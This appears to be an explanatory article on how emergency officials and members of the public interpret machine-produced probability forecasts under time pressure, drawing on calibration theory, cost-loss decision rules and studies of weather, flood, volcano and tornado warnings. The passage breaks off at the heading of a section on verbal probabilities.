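# How decision makers interpret precise machine probability estimates under time pressure

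## What does a probability estimate tell someone who must act?

A probability estimate is a stated chance that a defined event will happen or that a statement is true. Weather forecasters have used these estimates for generations. Emergency managers, doctors, families, military officers and political leaders now receive them too, often as an exact percentage from a computer model. Research on how they interpret these figures, and how time pressure changes their interpretation, comes from meteorology, medicine, intelligence analysis and the study of how people use machine advice.

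Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a county duty officer opens a message from a flood-forecasting system giving a 30% chance that the river will top the levee beside a trailer park by 3:00. Moving the residents takes forty minutes, so the officer has ten minutes to decide. The flood probably won't happen, but a 30% chance may still be a very good reason to wake everyone up. Whether it is depends on how good the estimate is and how much harm would come from an unnecessary evacuation or from failing to evacuate before a flood.

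### How good is the number?

A 30% flood forecast can be judged only as part of a run of forecasts, because on any one night the river either tops the levee or it doesn't. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats calibration as a comparison between the world a predictor hypothesises and the real one, with calibration error measuring how easily a statistical test can tell the two apart.

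Discrimination is how well estimates separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not. Precision is how finely someone states an estimate, such as 23.4% rather than "about a quarter", and anyone can add a decimal place without knowing more.

Three imaginary forecasters estimate the chance of a flood at the trailer park for the same twenty storms on the officer's river, six of which flood it. Adams gives 30% for every storm. Baker gives 10% for ten storms, one of which floods the park, and 50% for the other ten, five of which do. Clark sorts the storms into the same two groups but gives 2.3% for the first ten and 91.7% for the second.

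Adams is perfectly calibrated but close to useless, because the officer gets the same 30% for a drizzle and a cloudburst. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) points out that always reporting an event's long-run frequency can satisfy calibration without helping anyone choose an action in a particular case. Baker is calibrated and also discriminates between storms that are more and less likely to flood. Clark discriminates as well as Baker and is the most precise of the three, but is badly wrong, because only half the storms given a 91.7% chance of flooding do flood.

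The Brier score combines all this into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a perfect score is zero. For Adams, each of the six floods contributes 0.7² = 0.49 and each of the fourteen dry nights 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is (6 × 0.49 + 14 × 0.09) / 20 = 0.21. Baker gets 0.17. Clark gets 0.26, which is worse than Adams's score even though Adams cannot tell one storm from another.

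*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the score is the sum of a term for calibration and a term for how informative the forecasts are. Clark's 0.26 is 0.09 for miscalibration plus the same 0.17 that Baker has. More informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated.

Brier (1950), who invented the score, described real forecasters like Clark. His paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance was below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time; when it was 80% or more, rain fell 50% of the time. The forecaster could tell which days were more likely to be wet but gave the wrong probabilities. This is fairly easy to correct, since someone with enough past records can relabel "90%" as "50%", but relabelling would not help Adams tell storms apart.

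Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting a probability they did not believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p and reports f, the expected penalty is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when the forecaster reports their actual belief, f = p.

In practice, twenty storms would be far too few to establish any of this. If storms of a certain kind cause floods 25% of the time, about a quarter of sets of ten such storms will include one flood or none, and a forecaster who had given each storm a 10% chance of flooding would appear accurate. Emergencies are rare, so a claim that an emergency forecast is calibrated often rests on few cases or on milder events.

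### When is 30% high enough?

Meteorologists have a standard way to turn a probability into a decision, the cost-loss model, which goes back to the early twentieth century. Suppose that full protection costs C whether or not the event happens, and that the unprotected loss is L if it does. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, set out the derivation. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs pL. Acting is cheaper when pL > C, which is to say when

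p > C/L.

If acting costs C and an unprotected loss costs L, the ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which acting is better than doing nothing. If an evacuation costs 10 and an unprotected flood costs 100, in the same unit, the threshold is 10%. When the probability of a flood is 30%, evacuating costs 10 and not evacuating costs 30 on average, so the officer should evacuate. Over ten such nights, the county would pay 100 for evacuations instead of about 300 for floods. All ten evacuations would be correct decisions, even though about seven would prove unnecessary.

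The rule also shows how much precision the officer needs. The answer is the same whether the true figure is 23.4%, 30% or 41%. Small differences can change the answer only near 10%, where the two courses have almost the same expected loss.

Here is what the three forecasters' figures would cost people who follow the rule through all twenty storms, with L = 100 and three different costs of protection:

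| Forecaster | Stated chances | Brier score | Total expense, C = 5 | Total expense, C = 20 | Total expense, C = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 30% always | 0.21 | 100 | 400 | 600 |
| Baker | 10% or 50% | 0.17 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Clark | 2.3% or 91.7% | 0.26 | 150 | 300 | 700 |

Someone whose protection costs 20 does as well with Clark as with Baker, and better than with Adams, because Clark's figures, though badly calibrated, happen to fall on the right sides of the 20% threshold. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a forecaster who is nearly always right but swaps 49% and 51%, and who is clearly more useful than one who says 50% every day. But Clark's errors cost money at the other two thresholds. With C = 5, people who follow the 2.3% figure skip protection they should buy, and with C = 60, people who follow the 91.7% figure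 buy protection that isn't worth the price.

Baker's extra skill does not help anyone whose threshold lies outside the range from 10% to 50%. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) explains, in terms of medical classification, that the value of a set of beliefs depends on where they lie relative to the decision threshold as well as on how widely they spread.

Real thresholds tend to be low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published cost-loss ratios of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Low thresholds are a problem for any service that gives only a yes or a no. Richardson computed the value of five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for users with different ratios. The yes/no version was worth up to 40% of a perfect forecast to users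 with a ratio near 0.3, and nothing to those below 0.2. Probabilities from the same centre's system benefited a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold. These are machine-made event probabilities, but the calculation assumes ideal users who always follow the rule.

### What the simple rule leaves out

Acting rarely prevents the whole loss. If evacuating the trailer park saves the people but leaves 40 of the 100 in damage, the officer spends 10 to prevent a loss of 60, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 17%. Richardson shows that the rule still holds when the threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting can prevent.

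The simple rule also minimises average expense, which may be the wrong aim for an office that one disaster could ruin. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated months of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with C/L = 0.1. Average losses were lowest when the system raised false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard. Losses in the worst months were lowest when that rate was 23%. An official who evacuates "too often" by the simple rule may therefore be making the right choice for limiting the worst losses.

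The officer can also wait. Suppose a gauge reading due in five minutes will move the 30% estimate to either 5% or 55%, with equal chances. If evacuation will still cost 10, waiting is better because the average falls to 7.5. Half the time the officer stands down and accepts an average loss of 5, and half the time the officer evacuates at a cost of 10. If the delay raises the cost of evacuation to 15, the average is 10, the same as evacuating now. The decision therefore depends on how far the next forecast is likely to move, which a single percentage does not show. Jewson and colleagues developed a procedure for this choice and tested it on real temperature forecasts. Overall it beat the simpler strategies they compared it with, though not at every setting.

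Besides wasting time, false alarms may make people less likely to act on later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use Aesop's fable to illustrate this. In their example, responding to an alarm costs $60 of the villagers' time and can save $600 of sheep, so the boy should raise the alarm when the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%. A boy who followed this rule could be wrong up to 90% of the time. When the model assumes that compliance falls as false alarms become more common, the best threshold for issuing a public warning rises to about 59% on the simplest assumptions. The size of this increase depends on a compliance curve that Roulston and Smith chose for convenience, and they say the real one is poorly understood.

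### Why a calibrated estimate can still lead to a bad decision

Even if the forecast is calibrated and the threshold is correct, the officer can still misread the number in four ways.

A probability estimate may not make clear which event it describes. "30% that the river will top the levee" could refer to anywhere along the levee or just the trailer park, and to any time before 3:00 or 3:00 itself. People disagree even about much more familiar events. The National Academies' *Uncertainty in Decision Making* describes a small study that asked residents of five cities what a "30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, that rain falls on three out of ten days like this one. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred "30 percent of the time", followed by "in 30 percent of the area".

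People can misjudge the size of a probability even when they understand what event it refers to. According to the National Academies, people sometimes inflate small probabilities and sometimes round them down to zero, depending in part on their experience. For example, a parent who reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine may worry, while a doctor who has vaccinated hundreds of children and never seen a seizure may give the same figure little weight. Verbal probabilities such as "likely" add another source of error because readers attach different numbers to them.

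Readers also misjudge how reliable an estimate is. A 30% from dense gauges and a tested model looks the same as a 30% that repeats the long-run average. Intelligence agencies use a separate term, analytic confidence, for how well founded an estimate is. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) describes the 1997 flood at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The weather service had issued its long-range outlook as two river heights with no margin of error, and residents generally did not realise that the water could go much higher. It rose several feet above the forecast, which was within the expected error. The outlook gave heights rather than probabilities, and the city had months to prepare, but the officer at 2:10 has even less chance to ask about the margin of error. Including it in the message may not solve the problem. The Council warns that uncertainty information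 can delay life-saving action in a short-notice emergency, but that leaving it out can also delay action, because people who remember past misses will doubt the forecast anyway.

Finally, the reader may understand the estimate perfectly and still choose the wrong action. An officer who hears 30% as "probably not" in effect sets the threshold for acting at 50%, and loses 20 on average each time. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested this step almost in isolation. Students played 100 rounds, with no stated deadline, in which they could pay a known amount to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens. One group saw the exact chance of loss each time. When protection cost 25, that group bought it in 78% of the rounds in which buying was the better choice. Risk aversion can't explain the shortfall, since it would have made them buy more.

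Sometimes decision makers can't take the right action. The National Academies noted in 2006 that the law barred the US Army Corps of Engineers from basing reservoir decisions on forecasts.

### What kinds of evidence bear on the question

Researchers have used surveys, vignettes, paid laboratory games and field records to study how people respond to risk information. Research on false alarms has used all four, and the results differ considerably. None of these studies gave a professional a machine's estimate of an event's probability and only minutes to decide.

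Surveys can reach many people who have experienced real warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States and matched them to their counties' tornado-warning records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action, or even correlate with the ratio they believed their county had. Such surveys can show what people believe and remember, but they rely on people's own accounts of what they did, and counties with many false alarms differ from other counties in many ways.

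A vignette gives the reader a written scenario and asks for a response. Researchers can use one to put a busy doctor or a general into an emergency that almost never occurs, and change a single figure between versions. However, a wrong answer has no consequences for participants. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) uses a task somewhere between a vignette and a game. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid. Lim and colleagues report that lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change compliance in that study.

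Paid games attach money to the choice and assign conditions at random, so they can show cause. In Bolton and Katok's game, students who had seen more false alarms became less willing to follow a forecast that called for a change from their usual choice, and the effect was larger when they received only a recommendation without the probability. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) describes a paid online experiment in which members of the British public bid for protection against extreme seasons. Frequent false alarms lowered bids after a warning, but the stated probability had a much larger effect. People who see the number seem to keep using it after a few false alarms, which is mildly good news for the officer. However, the participants were not professionals, and they played for points worth small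 sums.

Casualty records reflect decisions made under real danger and time pressure. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 onwards and found more deaths and injuries where false alarms were more common, after allowing for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. The survey by Lim and colleagues pointed in the opposite direction. But casualty records do not show who received a warning, how they understood it, or whether a percentage would have made them act sooner.

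## How do people use percentages in warnings of dangerous weather?

Americans have heard rain forecasts as percentages since 1965, and weather is still the field where researchers have learned the most about how people use such numbers. Most people make better choices with the percentages than without them, at least when researchers pay them to choose well. They are much worse at explaining what the percentages mean, and they often ignore a 10% or 20% chance even when it is high enough to justify acting.

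### A 30% chance of what?

In the five-city survey mentioned earlier, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) paid 750 people in public places to pick the best and worst of three interpretations: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is what meteorologists mean. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning as the best. Only a fifth to a third of people in the four European cities did, and people there most often chose it as the worst. A few respondents gave other interpretations, such as that three in ten meteorologists expected rain or that 30 of every 100 clouds were black.

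People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day think that it will definitely rain. A duty officer who misread the levee forecast in the same way would be sure of a flood along a third of the levee, when the forecast means that there will probably be no flood.

These mistakes may not change what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose days, 54% for time and 51% for region. People can evidently learn from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella even if they can't explain the number, but very few get that kind of practice with floods or tornadoes.

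The exact place a percentage refers to can matter more. In 1980 Murphy and colleagues gave 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly students, longer and more carefully worded options. Hardly anyone thought the percentage meant the share of the time or the region that would have rain. 56% thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, and only 39% chose the official meaning, the chance of rain at any one point in it. If ten communities each have an independent 10% chance of flooding, the chance that at least one floods is 65%. Neighbouring places tend to flood together, so the real gap between the chance for one community and the chance for the whole area is smaller, but a county manager still needs to know which one the forecast gives.

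Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend adding a sentence that says what the percentage refers to. This is easy and sensible, but they did not test it, and official explanations have sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service told readers on its website that a 30–70% chance meant rain was "possible" and also that it would fall "in some places". An Italian town warned readers on its website not to interpret the percentage as a share of the time or the region, then explained it as the chance of rain "somewhere in this region".

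### When in the next ten years, or the next hour?

A warning usually gives the chance of an event over some period, and readers have to work out what that implies for today. In a 2008 New Zealand rehearsal for a volcanic eruption in Auckland, one bulletin gave a 25–50% chance of an eruption within 24 hours, rising to 75–90% within 48 hours. *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) reports that participants disagreed afterwards about whether a 50% chance was low, or was high enough to need immediate action.

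Doyle and colleagues then surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and most of the rest officials, emergency workers or utility staff. For one question, participants read that there was a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption over the next ten years and rated how likely an eruption was in particular years. If the risk is constant, year 1 and year 10 should get the same rating. Among people who read "in the next 10 years", 23 rated year 10 as more likely than year 1, six rated it as less likely and 45 rated the two years the same. The difference was smaller, and not statistically significant, among people who read "within the next 10 years".

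Many participants also seem to have made a larger error, applying the chance for the whole decade to a single year. If the risk is constant, a 68–88% chance over ten years means only about an 11–19% chance in any single year, which counts as "unlikely" on the survey's scale. Yet about six in ten participants rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. Some may have read the question about year 10 as "by year 10", in which case a higher rating for the later year would be correct.

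In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues found that people again judged an eruption more likely towards the end of the period when forecasts covered less than a week rather than ten years. Changing "in" to "within" no longer helped, and scientists did no better than anyone else. If the duty officer's 30% chance of a flood by 3:00 a.m. is spread evenly over the fifty minutes, there is about a 16% chance of a flood in the first twenty-five minutes. An officer who imagines the water arriving just before 3:00 will overestimate the time available.

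A smaller probability can also be more urgent than a larger one if it covers a shorter period. A 50% chance of an eruption over ten days is about 7% a day if the risk is constant, so a 20% chance today is a better reason to leave now. When Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked scientists and non-scientists whether to evacuate an imaginary town, more chose to evacuate in the less likely of two scenarios, because many did not understand how the probability related to the period.

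Better wording may help with part of this. *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (Doyle, McClure and colleagues, 2020) tested whether adding a time reference to the forecast would stop people discounting the risk today. The time reference reduced this tendency for aftershock forecasts of up to a week but not for forecasts of up to a year. The people surveyed had just lived through the earthquakes near Wellington, but they were rating likelihoods on a questionnaire and did not have to make decisions under time pressure.

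### What do emergency managers do with the numbers?

Most experiments on weather forecasts use students or other members of the public. *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts* (Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues, 2019) draws on an online survey sent to 1,350 county emergency managers in the United States, of whom 231 replied. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had at least ten years' experience, and almost four in five reported a flood within the past decade.

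Each manager imagined a forecast that a destructive flood might strike within three months and threaten a community of 1,000 homes. One version of the forecast said that "1 out of every 10 homes" could be severely damaged or destroyed without immediate action. Another gave "a 0.1 probability that homes could be" damaged or destroyed. Of the managers who read "1 out of every 10", 32% called the loss not at all acceptable, compared with 13% of those who read "0.1 probability". The managers also rated how likely they were to activate a costly emergency plan on a seven-point scale. One of the three highest ratings was chosen by 68% of those who read "1 out of every 10" and 39% of those who read the decimal.

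"1 out of every 10 homes" and "a 0.1 probability that homes could be damaged" can describe different risks, although Wernstedt and colleagues treat them as numerically equivalent. The first suggests that about 100 of the 1,000 homes will be hit if the forecast is right. The second could mean a 10% chance of losing all 1,000 homes and a 90% chance of losing none. The average loss is 100 homes either way, but a manager could reasonably treat a near-certain loss of 100 homes differently from a small chance of a catastrophe. Wernstedt and colleagues attribute the difference in responses to trouble with numbers, and suggest that the zero in "0.1" may make the loss seem less possible. The difference shows that wording matters to professionals, but not how much of the effect comes from poor numeracy.

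Other managers saw the same forecasts with "9 out of every 10" or "0.9". Of those who saw "9 out of every 10", 69% gave the emergency plan a high rating, almost exactly the same share as for "1 out of every 10". Responding similarly to both forecasts is not necessarily a mistake, since the prospect of losing 100 homes may already be enough to justify the plan.

Another question gives clearer evidence that professionals can be inconsistent, because its two versions had identical outcomes and probabilities. Wernstedt and colleagues asked the managers to choose between two plans for 100 threatened homes. When the researchers described one plan as certain to save 25 homes and the other as having a 25% chance of saving them all, 65% chose the certain plan. When they described the same certain result as the destruction of 75 homes, only 9% chose it.

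Managers may have personal reasons to act on a low probability. When asked to imagine that they had ignored a forecast and a flood had followed, 64% were worried about their jobs to some degree, compared with 18% when they imagined that they had acted and no flood had come. Yet the thresholds that managers state can be high. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study that asked German emergency managers how likely a storm would have to be before they started preparing. About 30% said 50%, and about 35% said 70%. If preparing costs much less than being caught unprepared, those thresholds are too high.

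All these managers were professionals, and the numbers were at least meant as event probabilities. But nobody told the American managers that a machine had produced the forecast, and a three-month flood outlook doesn't create the time pressure that a message at 2:10 a.m. does.

### Do percentages lead to better decisions?

Surveys like these show that people respond differently to different wordings, but they rarely show which response is better. Susan Joslyn's group at the University of Washington has tested which is better in the laboratory by giving people a decision with known costs. In the group's main task, a student is in charge of keeping a town's roads free of ice. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) reports the results, and *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014)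 describes three experiments in detail.

In the largest study, 304 students decided whether to salt roads on each of 120 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 a night. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 penalty. The action threshold was therefore one-sixth, or about 17%. The money was imaginary, but students received one real dollar for every $1,000 above $24,000 they finished with, so a student who played well could earn about $5 to $10.

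All the students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw only that. A second group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, and a third saw it as a number of "days like this" out of 100. The remaining students also got advice on whether to salt from a "Decision Support Aid", which the instructions described as an advanced computer system that accounted for the forecast, its uncertainty and the costs. The advice always followed the 17% rule. The probabilities were calibrated, at least when LeClerc grouped similar nights together.

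LeClerc scored each decision by its average cost over many such nights, so luck did not affect the scores. The shortfall in the table is how much more a student's decisions cost per night than the best possible ones. The two error columns cover nights when the chance of freezing was close to the threshold.

| What students saw with the temperature | Average shortfall per night | Salted when the chance was below 17% | Did not salt when the chance was 17–23% | Trust in the forecast, out of 5 |
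|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Advice from the computer | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
| A percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| Days out of 100 | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

Students who saw a probability in either form did better overall and trusted the forecasts more. But when the chance of freezing was just high enough to justify salting, students with a percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, more often than students who had only the temperature.

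Students who saw the probabilities could make more of these mistakes and still come out ahead because the probabilities helped them avoid the expensive ones. Mistakes near the threshold cost little. On a night with a 20% chance of freezing, leaving the roads unsalted costs $1,200 on average, only $200 more than salting them. On a night with a 50% chance, it costs $3,000 on average, $2,000 more than salting.

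The students' accounts help explain why they did not salt when the probability was low. Few described a clear rule, but those who used a percentage threshold set it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two of the 155 students who were given a probability described anything like comparing the cost of salting with the penalty.

The advantage of seeing a probability also depended on whether the first forecasts were accurate. The table covers students who received sixty relatively accurate forecasts and then sixty with twice the error. All the groups did worse on the second set, but the decline was smaller for those who saw probabilities. Among students who started with the poor forecasts, the format made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. Early accuracy may matter a good deal for a new forecasting system.

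The computer's advice was the best available, yet students who received it did not do significantly better than students given only a temperature. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the advice to some students, either by showing the 17% calculation or by saying that the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation raised their trust or significantly reduced their average costs, although students with advice made somewhat fewer errors near the threshold. LeClerc suggests that people want to apply their own tolerance for risk, which a bare instruction does not let them do.

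In a third experiment, students who saw both the advice and a probability made better decisions than students who saw only a temperature. But when the chance of freezing was 17–23% and the computer recommended salt, the students who saw both left the roads unsalted 60% of the time. This is one of the few weather experiments that combine an event probability with a stated machine source, and it suggests that people will overrule correct machine advice when the percentage beside it looks small to them. However, the participants were students choosing at their own pace, and LeClerc did not compare them directly with a group that saw only the percentage.

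### What happens after false alarms, and who benefits?

LeClerc and Joslyn's study of false alarms used the same road-salting task with 354 students and found that reducing false alarms did not significantly change compliance. The study's press release, PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, gives the more practical finding in its title. Trust fell when the weather did not match a single-value forecast, but it fell much less when the forecast had included a probability. This makes sense because a warm night contradicts a forecast of ice but not a forecast of a 20% chance of ice.

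Wernstedt and colleagues' survey asked emergency managers to imagine responding unnecessarily to a flood forecast. Afterwards, 18% said they would be less willing to act next time, but 48% of those asked about a manager in another county expected that person to be less willing. The managers may have described themselves too favorably, and their view of their colleagues may be more accurate.

Percentages can help people who aren't especially good with numbers, despite a common worry that they don't. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, set out to test how far people's abilities and backgrounds affect their use of probability forecasts. Grounds and Joslyn published further results in 2018, summarised by Gulacsik (2019) in *The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making*. All but a small group with very low numeracy did better with probabilities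 than with conventional forecasts, whatever their level of education. That group may not have benefited from the probabilities, but its decisions were no worse.

The way a forecast is presented can also affect how quickly people use it. *Communication of uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Marimo, Kaplan and colleagues, 2012) describes a paid task at the University of Exeter in which students picked the more probable of several temperature outcomes. Students who had information about uncertainty chose better on average, and they answered faster when it came in a graph rather than a table. An emergency manager might value the time saved, but deciding whether to evacuate people is much harder than picking the more probable temperature.

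### Should a tornado warning include the odds?

The US National Weather Service warns of tornadoes by drawing a polygon on a map. Everyone inside it gets the same warning, although the chance of a tornado may be several times higher at one end than at the other. *The Visual Language of Tornado Warnings* (Fields, 2025) reports that warnings came an average of eight to ten minutes before touchdown from 2016 to 2020, and that about 70% of warnings are false alarms.

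In two experiments, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, compared the plain polygon with five versions that showed how likely a tornado was in different places. Two versions used colour and three used only numbers. People who saw any of the five understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more than people who saw the plain polygon.

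The effect of seeing probabilities on people's decisions depended on where the edge of the polygon was. When the edge was drawn at a 10% chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made more correct decisions about sheltering where the chance was high, but fewer where it was low. The expected value of their decisions was no different from that of people who saw the plain polygon. Expected value here is the average result, counting both the cost of sheltering and the losses from tornadoes. When the edge was drawn at around 30%, people who saw probabilities achieved a higher expected value.

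The most likely explanation is that the probability at which people choose to act is closer to 30% than to 10%, as it was for the students salting roads. With a plain polygon drawn at 10%, everyone inside gets a warning but can't see how low their chance may be. When the percentages are shown, many people who see a 12% chance stay where they are, while others who see a 60% chance take shelter when they might have ignored the plain polygon.

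The trailer-park example shows how these effects can cancel out. Suppose sheltering means a loss of 10 and being caught in the open means a loss of 100. Someone with a 12% chance of being hit loses 2 more on average by staying put than by sheltering, while someone with a 60% chance loses 50 more. One extra person sheltering at 60% therefore makes up for 25 people who wrongly stay put at 12%. If the polygon's boundary is set at 30%, far fewer people inside it see a number they are inclined to dismiss, so showing the probabilities does less harm and can still do as much good.

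The right boundary for a warning polygon depends on how hard it is to shelter, so forecasters should not necessarily draw every polygon at 30%. Someone with a basement can reasonably act on a much smaller chance than someone who must drive to a shelter. A 10% chance may also be useful to people who don't shelter. Qin and colleagues interviewed people with experience of tornadoes, who said that they would not shelter at 10% but would look for more information and pass it on. These responses are sensible when the storm is an hour away, but they could use up most of an eight-minute warning.

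Colour is popular with designers of warnings, but it caused several misunderstandings in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Gulacsik describes some ways colours can mislead. People are used to maps in which colours show wind speed or rainfall, so they may think a darker area will have a more violent storm rather than a more likely one. They also disagree about the order of the colours. In a 2004 study of the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts, 58% of participants ranked the colours in a different order from the official scale.

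Fields also compared traditional and probabilistic tornado warnings, using 347 participants, and the result looks less favourable to probabilities. Averaged over three simulated warnings, people who saw the traditional version rated a tornado as more likely and more severe and were more inclined to protect themselves. The probabilistic version did not seem to take significantly more mental effort. Fields's interpretation is that the people who became less worried were those far from the storm's path. If so, the probabilistic warning did what a good probability forecast should do. But participants only rated their intentions and faced no consequences for being wrong, so the experiment can't show which warning leads to better decisions.

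### Can people keep up when the forecast changes?

In a real storm the probability changes every few minutes, and people must keep deciding whether to act or wait. Gulacsik tested this with 489 students and 40 simulated storms. Each storm approached the student's imaginary home in seven steps, and at each step the student saw a new forecast and could take shelter, decide against it, or wait.

Students lost 1,500 points if a tornado caught them. The penalty for sheltering rose from 303 points at the first step to 447 at the last, to represent the growing danger of going outside. Waiting had no penalty for the first three steps, then a penalty of 20 points each time. For a student making a final choice, the probability above which sheltering was the better option therefore rose from about 20% at the first step to about 30% at the last. Students had to keep track of this threshold while the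 tornado probability was also changing.

People can use percentages in warnings of dangerous weather reasonably well. Gulacsik compared ordinary watches and warnings with colours, percentages, ranges of percentages, and colours combined with ranges. Students chose caution most often with watches and warnings, but they made their best decisions, and understood and trusted the forecast most, when it included numbers. So people can use a sequence of probabilities and do not necessarily need a simpler code just because the situation is changing.

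The students were penalized for waiting but did not face a real deadline. They took between 19 and 51 minutes to finish the decision task, and experiments with a countdown are a harder test. The students had also completed ten practice storms and knew exactly what each choice would cost. The duty officer would probably know neither the cost of a false evacuation nor the size of the loss that an evacuation might prevent.

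### How far do the findings reach?

In *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, Ripberger and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of how probabilities in risk messages affect people's decisions, intentions and behaviour. Their main conclusions were that average people can understand and use probabilities if forecasters present them carefully, and that well-presented probabilities generally improve decisions. Mylne and Roberts (2024) reached much the same view in *People don't understand probabilities*, a review for the UK's Met Office, though they accepted that some people will not benefit.

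The experiments on road salting and tornadoes support both conclusions, but the condition about presentation lets someone blame the forecaster's presentation whenever a percentage fails to help. Qin and colleagues' 10% polygon is a counterexample because people understood the probabilities better and trusted the warning more, but still got no better results overall. Good presentation cannot guarantee good decisions if people set the wrong probability threshold for acting.

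The reviews' conclusions are also mainly about the public. Wernstedt and colleagues noted that almost all earlier research on the use of forecasts in weather disasters had examined the general public, and they knew of too few field studies of emergency managers. Students who decide whether to salt roads in an experiment, for small prizes, don't face legal duties, angry residents or colleagues asking for a decision. Professionals have more practice with forecasts, but practice does not remove every bias, as shown by the managers who reversed their choice when the wording changed from "saved" to "destroyed".

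Fundel and colleagues describe one way to study professionals under normal working conditions. The German weather service gave emergency managers an online system with five displays of the probability of high winds, heavy rain or thunderstorms, and recorded which displays the control centres chose and when. These records can show what busy people look at, which may differ from what they say they prefer, but can't show on their own whether the managers made better decisions.

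German managers' answers about when they would prepare for a storm varied too much for any single yes-or-no warning to suit them all. But Fundel and colleagues also found that using probabilities instead is difficult in practice, because emergency managers often have to respond to official warnings rather than to their own reading of the weather. If a manager's procedures begin only when the official warning arrives, a better forecast will not help.

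Computers have produced many of these probabilities for decades. Forecasters commonly run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, which gives a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs produce a flood, the raw estimate is 30%, which forecasters can then adjust using past results. AI models, which learn from weather records instead of solving the equations of the atmosphere, now produce ensembles too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI ensemble operationally in July 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025.

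An emergency manager may not be able to tell whether a 30% chance came from an AI model, a conventional model or a forecaster's judgement. Most experiments on weather warnings did not present the forecast as the work of a machine, so they offer little guidance on whether knowing the source would change the response. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check, whatever their source. The German weather service judged its conventional probability forecasts to be sufficiently calibrated for weather that occurs on about one to ten days a year in a given place. Its checks gave unstable results for rarer events, and floods that top a levee are usually that rare.

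## Are words or numbers understood more reliably?

People often misread percentages, but they agree much less about the meaning of "likely" than about the meaning of a number, even when they have just seen an official definition. Readers also take words as hints about what to do, and those hints can be wrong. Forecasters still often choose words. Lenhardt and colleagues (2020) found that 99.9% of the probability forecasts in US National Weather Service tweets used verbal probabilities such as "likely".

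### "A serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

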